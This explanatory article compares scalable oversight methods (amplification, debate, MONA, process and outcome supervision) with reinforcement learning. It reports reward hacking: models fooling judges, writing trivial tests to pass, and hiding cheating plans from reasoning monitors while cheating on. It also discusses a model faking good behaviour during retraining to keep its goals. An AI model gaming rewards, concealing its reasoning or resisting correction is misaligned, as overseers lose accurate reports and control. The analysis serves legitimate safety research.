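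Gould and colleagues (2026) simulated training with best-of-n sampling. They had a model write n solutions and kept the solution that did best with the judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most effective arguments added little, which suggests that a fixed critic might be enough. But in the DeepMind team's preliminary tests, training with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the model it criticizes.

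Best-of-n sampling can only select from what a model already produces. If a trick that fools the judge appears in one solution out of 10,000, the chance that ten samples include it is about 0.1% (1 − 0.9999^10), so the simulation would almost never find it. With RL, a single success makes the trick more likely next time, and it can eventually appear in nearly every solution. A fixed critic could therefore look adequate in the simulation and still fail in a long training run. Gould and colleagues also used few questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

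In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate to train the judge instead of the debaters. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued about whether an answer was correct. The researchers then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on these debates and the correct labels to classify answers. They used the average of the four models' predictions as labels to train the larger model. The table compares the larger model's accuracy after debate with its accuracy when the smaller models learned from a consultant or without any arguments.

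| Test | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 88.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 49.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

The gains over consultancy are small but consistent, at 0.5 to 1.1 points. The larger model learned once from a fixed set of labels and couldn't try answers out on the judge, so reward hacking was much less of a risk. The method also needs correct labels to train the smaller models. It may help a developer get more out of a limited supply of expert labels, but these results don't show that debate can withstand RL.

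### Tasks without known answers

Of these training experiments, the human-preference test came closest to a question without a fixed answer, but its result shows almost nothing about whether debate helps with matters of judgement. Lang and colleagues report that debate closed 70% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a model trained on correct labels. That gap was only two percentage points, from 48.8% to 50.8%, and guessing would score about 50%.

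The other training tests used problems with answers that a program could check. For mathematics, a developer would use RLVR, which was cheaper and more accurate than debate in the DeepMind experiment. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* also used verifiable tasks to test RL training with prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. It reports misaligned incentives even though Guan and Hou had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

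Debate could help less with a legal opinion or a research plan than results from mathematics suggest. If a mathematical solution has a definite error, a critic can point to it. Kenton and colleagues warn that it may be much harder for a model judge to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones when people disagree about what makes a plan good. Competition problems also have solutions short enough to check, which makes obfuscated arguments less of a danger.

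Testing on mathematics could also understate the benefit. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge had to solve the problem again to be sure. In a task where the reasoning matters, one serious flaw could settle the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by training a small model to debate in front of a small judge and having a stronger model, which takes no part in the training, grade the results. The stronger model's verdicts would be used in place of the missing answers. This would show whether debate helps a weak judge approach a stronger one's standard. It couldn't detect mistakes that both judges share, so people who know the subject would still have to check some of the answers.

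## Would amplification and debate arrive in time, or lose to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) already dominates wherever a program can check the answers, and amplification and debate are unlikely to displace it there. On work that no program can check, RL needs a judge, and models learn to fool judges. Amplification and debate could help with that problem, most likely as parts of RL systems.

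### Two deadlines

The first deadline is when more human data no longer improves models enough to justify its cost. Villalobos and colleagues' median date for using up public text is 2028, and getting more out of the same text might add one to three years. Amplification and debate don't have to meet this deadline, because RLVR can keep improving models in mathematics and programming with little new human text.

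The second deadline comes when models are so capable that the people or models grading them can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. On average, correct answers earn a − b more reward than wrong ones. Training stops favouring correct answers if this difference falls to zero, and favours wrong ones if it becomes negative. In the earlier example, where a model learns to fool its judge, the difference falls from 0.52 to 0.09.

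A model may outgrow its graders, and so reach this deadline, years earlier in competition mathematics than in law. It can also happen within one training run, as it did under ordinary RLAIF in the Google DeepMind experiment. Better judges delay the deadline, and each generation of models can supply judges for the next.

### Turning extra cost into delay

A method can be ready in time and still lose because it needs too many resources. In a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes resource-competitiveness, which means needing about the same resources as the alternative, from date-competitiveness, which means being ready as soon. He was more concerned about date-competitiveness. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also separates the competitiveness of the training process from that of the finished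 model. Debate has more trouble being competitive in training, since the finished model doesn't have to debate.

Needing more compute can delay a method. If a method multiplies the total compute required by c, and the compute for the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, a developer needs about ln(c) / ln(g) extra years to have enough. On a pessimistic reading of the DeepMind experiment, debate needs eight times as many training steps as RLAIF. The table is based on the assumptions that every step uses the same compute and that g is 5.

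| RL compute without debate, relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute from debate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (the most R1-Zero could have used) | 1.16 times | 1 month |
| 25% | 2.4 times | 7 months |
| 100% | 4.5 times | 11 months |

A company in a close race might refuse an 11-month delay. But it would have a good reason to accept one on tasks where training that uses less compute stops working. The delay also grows as developers shift compute towards RL, so adopting debate would have caused a shorter delay in early 2025 than it would now.

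### The 2019 dilemma

Kokotajlo's main argument starts from the conjecture that the most capable AI will combine the best algorithms, training objectives and data or environments, and that a system lacking any one of these will be much less competitive. On this view, a developer who wants to use debate or amplification has two options, both with a serious problem.

One option is to train a system by debate from the start. Debates cover a much narrower range than the tasks that would produce the most capable AI, so this system would fall behind. The other option is to train the most capable system first, then retrain it to debate. Kokotajlo worried that such a system would already have its own goals and might behave well during retraining only to protect them. The developer would have deliberately built a dangerous system and then have to fix it.

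His example of cutting-edge training was a population of large neural networks evolving in a variety of video games. Over several years, their intelligence would rise from a dog's level to a chimpanzee's, then approach a human's.

Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that amplification and debate rely on the assumption that language modelling is enough to build competitive AI, which he thought was probably true. He argued that language contains enough structure to teach high-level reasoning, and that the main purpose of the first very advanced system would be to help build the next one, a job that doesn't require skills such as fine control of a robot's hands.

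Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on both methods, was sceptical that predicting existing text or human demonstrations would be enough. But he also doubted that amplification and debate depended on prediction alone, because developers could train a language model on other objectives too. He imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that each update improves both and the question-answerer always has the agent's knowledge. He thought a question-answerer added afterwards would have less knowledge than the agent and couldn't supervise it well.

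*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) builds on this idea. It quotes the comment, attributes it to Christiano, and proposes training a model by amplification and debate together. A developer could add the two objectives with chosen weights, maximise the debate reward while requiring a minimum standard of imitation, or add the imitation score to the reward.

#### The cost of joint training

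Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano split this into whether an only slightly larger network could both play the game and answer questions about it, and whether joint training could find that network in only slightly more time. He thought the answer to both was probably yes, since the network would only have to report information it already had.

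Rohin Shah summarised the exchange for his Alignment Newsletter and concluded that joint training made the dilemma much weaker. He guessed that adding even an unrelated task would slow training less than tenfold, and that training on questions about the same game might improve play. Kokotajlo accepted the summary but was less confident. The safety methods now depended on the untested premise that joint training carries no large penalty. If joint training and retraining were both uncompetitive, these methods would be uncompetitive in general.

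Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought the best AI would come from learning to predict data. He took RL's few commercial uses as evidence that it was usually worse. Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would have favoured hand-written symbolic programs over neural networks twenty years earlier. But he conceded that his dilemma wouldn't arise if predicting text produced capable systems with no goals of their own.

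#### What later events settled

Hubinger and Maxwell were right that general-purpose AI would start with pretraining on text. Developers found that retraining a pretrained model to answer questions was relatively cheap. In a later update, Kokotajlo wrote that pretrained models probably aren't agents with goals or aware of their own situation, and that he should have doubted this less.

Christiano was right that prediction alone wouldn't remain competitive, since reasoning models, which rely heavily on RL, account for most of the recent acceleration in Epoch AI's index. Long RL training also gives new reason for part of Kokotajlo's worry, because it rewards models for pursuing results over many steps. His update applied only to pretrained models, before any such training.

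The evidence on joint training is encouraging but indirect. When DeepSeek finished R1's training with RL on both problems with checkable answers and general requests, the model became much better at general requests without getting worse at competition mathematics. The DeepMind team also trained one model in both debating roles, though the roles can interfere with each other. No developer has published a direct test, which would train a leading model twice with the same compute, once with debate among its objectives and once without.

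### Should developers reward the process or the outcome?

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) approached competitiveness by comparing two ways to supervise a system. Outcome supervision trains a system on its final results, as RLVR does. Process supervision divides the work into steps that people understand and evaluates each one. Amplification is close to process supervision when a person decides how to split the question. Debate has features of both, because the judge rules on the whole exchange but the debaters can examine individual steps.

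Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. The first is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. It could take decades to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects was right, but people can judge now whether the forecaster used good evidence. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed.

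The other reason is that a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure. For example, a system trained to raise a company's reported profits might distort the accounts because that is easier than improving the business. People have a better chance of noticing this if they understand and check each step.

Ought gives the example of researching whether to take an iron supplement. A system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one involved similar people and used a sound method, then combine those that passed. Developers could train each step on examples or feedback from people, without waiting to see whether the final advice improved anyone's health.

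#### The pressure to optimise end to end

Ought recognised that outcome supervision is hard to resist. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them because it worked much better. Suppose a developer builds the iron adviser from separate parts, then adjusts them all together to raise users' ratings. The ratings improve, but the part that assessed a study's quality may start to score studies higher when their conclusions please users.

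Ought hoped that systems trained on process could protect their own structure. One component would review proposed changes and reject any that made the system harder to understand, even if they improved results. Ivan Vendrov replied that developers would have little reason to install such a reviewer, because anyone running the system would face strong pressure to optimise it end to end for the result they wanted.

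Vendrov suggested that modular systems could win for economic reasons instead. A company building a robot arm might combine general vision and movement networks, because many customers could share the cost of training each. He thought this would work when training costs more than running the system. That probably isn't true of the most popular language models, which developers overtrain because running them is so expensive. Many companies now share training costs in another way, by adapting the same pretrained models. But Vendrov wasn't sure whether an adapted model would be as safe as a system built from understandable steps.

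Another commenter raised the more basic difficulty that, for many tasks, nobody knows the right process. Requiring a model to follow the steps people would use could stop it from finding better ones.

#### How outcome supervision pulled ahead in mathematics

For a time, process supervision appeared both safer and more effective. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two models that scored solutions to competition mathematics problems. One had learned from labels on each step, the other from whether the final answer was correct. A third model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each scoring model picked the one it ranked highest.

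The model trained on steps picked correct solutions 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. Its advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better, so developers had no commercial reason to avoid it. The researchers said they didn't know whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

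But the experiment mainly compared ways to choose among finished solutions, so it didn't show which kind of feedback would produce a better problem-solver after long RL training. It also used about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, which would be expensive to collect in every field. A 2022 DeepMind study had already found that process and outcome supervision led to similar accuracy on school mathematics problems, and that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. Process supervision mainly helped reduce errors in the reasoning.

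The comparison then changed with reasoning models such as R1-Zero, which became far better at mathematics even though DeepSeek never scored its reasoning. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether one was correct. Using a model to score steps also risked reward hacking, and retraining that model complicated the process.

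Outcome supervision had therefore become more practical for problems with checkable answers, but this didn't refute Ought's main arguments, which were about distant outcomes and measures that a system can game.

Outcome-trained models write out their reasoning, but supervising the process may still be hard. Anthropic warns that a model may systematically misrepresent the reasoning behind its answers. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide those plans and continued cheating. Judging the written steps may therefore make the reasoning look better without making it safer.

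### MONA

In a later version of process supervision, the model proposes a step and a reviewer rates how useful it looks before anyone knows how it turns out. The reviewer considers the long term, but later events don't affect the model's reward, so the model can't learn from them. Holden Karnofsky described this method in 2022, crediting mainly Christiano, and Google DeepMind researchers developed it in 2025 as MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

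In ordinary RL, leaving out any discount for delay, the credit for step t includes every later reward up to the final step T:

r_t + r_(t+1) + ... + r_T

Under MONA, the credit is

r_t + a_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward and a_t is the reviewer's approval. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program, which earns no immediate reward, then writes the program and earns a reward of 1 if it passes. The numbers below are made up.

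| Tests | Reviewer's rating | Chance that the program passes | Credit for the tests in ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.2 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Ordinary RL teaches the model to write trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes that incentive. DeepMind researchers tested language models on a similar task and found that MONA prevented this kind of multi-step hacking.

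MONA differs from Ought's proposal because the reviewer supervises the model's proposed actions without having to understand how it reached them. In Karnofsky's version, a model could think unseen for five hours before proposing an email, provided it couldn't affect the outside world meanwhile.

MONA also gives up some of RL's power, because the model gets no credit for an unusual step that succeeds for reasons the reviewer didn't foresee. One critic expects this drawback to be small today, or even a benefit, but very large for systems that could transform the economy. Late in a long project, a reviewer might have to repeat most of the work to judge whether the next step makes sense. The model can still win approval with a misleading explanation of a single step.

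MONA therefore needs capable reviewers, and debate might help. A critic could point out problems with a proposed step before the reviewer rates it. This would combine two partial solutions, since MONA removes the reward for plans that exploit later steps and debate would make each step harder to misrepresent.

### How the methods compare in 2026

| | RLVR | RLAIF | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
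| Needs from people | Problems and reliable automatic checks | Instructions for the judge and checks on its verdicts | A way to split questions and combine the answers | Rules for the debate and checks on the judge |
| Where it applies | Mathematics, programming, games and other tasks with clear results | Any task that a model can grade | Tasks that divide into easier parts | Questions where a critic can show the judge a flaw |
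| Extra cost | Running the checks, which can be slow | A judge has to read every answer | Several model calls for each training question in every round | Critiques, longer verdicts and more training steps |
| Main failure | The model exploits a faulty check, or never succeeds and learns nothing | The model learns to fool the judge | Errors build up, or the parts miss something important | The judge rewards persuasion, or nobody can locate the flaw |
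| Maturity | Standard for reasoning models | In regular use, usually alongside other rewards | The full method remains in research, but developers often distil longer reasoning | Research experiments |

Amplification mainly changes how a developer produces training examples, while the other methods differ in where the reward comes from. A developer can therefore use several of them to train one model.

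### What have developers adopted?

There is no public record of a developer training a released model by debate, or by the original version of amplification, in which a person splits up the questions. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so one may have tried it without saying so. But developers have published methods that use some of the same ideas.

The closest example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that DeepSeek released in November 2025 for writing mathematical proofs. A proof in ordinary language has no final number for a program to check, so DeepSeek trained a second model, called a verifier, to find faults in proofs and score them. Experts scored the first proofs. A verifier rewarded only for the right score could invent faults to justify it, so DeepSeek also used a model to check whether the faults were real.

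The proof-writing model then learned by RL from the verifier's scores. It was also rewarded for judging its own work accurately, which encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before finishing. DeepSeek reported a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

As the proofs improved, they became harder for the verifier to judge. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each difficult proof, checked the faults it reported, and trained it on the combined verdict. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced the experts' scores. This is a form of amplification, because extra computation produces a better judgement and training teaches the verifier to reach that judgement with less. The method is less like debate, since no model earned a reward for defeating an opponent in front of a judge.

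Moonshot AI used a simpler kind of self-criticism to train Kimi K2 in 2025. On requests without checkable answers, the model compared its own responses using written criteria, and those comparisons determined the reward. Moonshot also kept training the model as a judge on problems with verifiable answers, hoping that its better judgement would carry over to the other requests. The method depends heavily on this transfer, but a model that can recognise a correct program may still judge essays poorly.

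#### Plans and research agendas

Debate has a larger role in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for making advanced AI safe. It is one version of "amplified oversight", the plan's term for using AI to help supervise AI. Developers could use the previous generation of AI, once they had made it safe, as the judge for a new model.

A critic of the plan objected that no current model is fully safe, so each generation would probably pass on its faults and might add more. A defender replied that the faults could instead decrease, because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on those situations. Who is right depends partly on how accurate the judge is at the start. So far, the training evidence comes mostly from mathematics.

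The critic also questioned how debate could supervise an agent that acts over many steps. The defender answered that the debate could happen after the agent had finished, and that on deployed systems it would serve as an audit. Such an audit can reveal a problem but can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Anthropic researchers have also worked on debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes debates between models with a human moderator as his group's main agenda for this problem. The aim was to help people understand why an answer was correct without having to trust the model. The talk describes research and doesn't show that Anthropic uses debate to train its products.

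### Which method is likely to win?

#### RL could win outright

RL could make amplification and debate unnecessary if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. Better RL environments could have a similar effect by making it possible to score more kinds of work reliably. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to write proofs less than a year after DeepSeek left them out of R1's training, which suggests that the range of usable tasks can expand quickly.

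RL also has an advantage over the version of amplification that imitates people. The computer scientist Wei Dai illustrated this with the task of designing a secure code. The task includes trying to break each candidate, so the person guiding the process would have to know how to divide codebreaking into smaller questions. That might limit the system to known attacks, whereas a model trained with RL could discover an attack that no expert would think to look for.

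Still, the evidence for transfer is too weak to expect RL on tasks with checkable answers to beat amplification and debate in every field, and using a model's judgements as rewards for other tasks brings back the problem of reward hacking. Convincing evidence of transfer would be a model trained mostly on mathematics and programming that gave legal or strategic advice which experts preferred to that of leading professionals, even after careful checking.

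#### The methods could divide the tasks

Developers could use RLVR where answers are checkable, and amplification or debate elsewhere. Testing an answer with a program costs much less than running a critic, so developers have no reason to use a critic where a program can do the job. A critic could be worth its cost in a field where the alternative is a judge that the model soon learns to fool.

The boundary would keep moving, though. Verifiers for mathematical proofs already let RL train on some work that previously couldn't be checked. Debate also hasn't been shown to work on the tasks this arrangement would leave to it, because the main training experiments used problems with known answers. And companies usually want one model for many kinds of work, so they will often combine rewards from different methods in the same training run.

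#### RL could absorb the useful parts

This seems the most likely outcome. Debate already trains models by RL, so a developer with a model judge can add a critic without replacing the rest of the system. Amplification can supply initial examples for tasks where RL would otherwise find no successes. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a company will adopt a complicated system of verifiers if it improves results.

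Developers may keep the parts of debate that raise scores and drop the parts that make it trustworthy. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. A company paying for the compute would therefore be tempted to stop there, under the same pressure to optimise for results that Vendrov describes. But the theoretical arguments for debate depend on a longer exchange, in which debaters can narrow a dispute or answer a false accusation. A single critique could make a model more accurate without giving much assurance that it is honest.

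Public pressure or regulation could change these incentives. Kokotajlo noted that an uncompetitive safety method would still be useful if governments stopped companies from building more competitive but dangerous systems, though he thought this would be hard. Ought expected people to switch to supervising the process for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and the methods were good enough by then. Debate would therefore have to be tested on legal, scientific and policy questions before companies need to rely on it.
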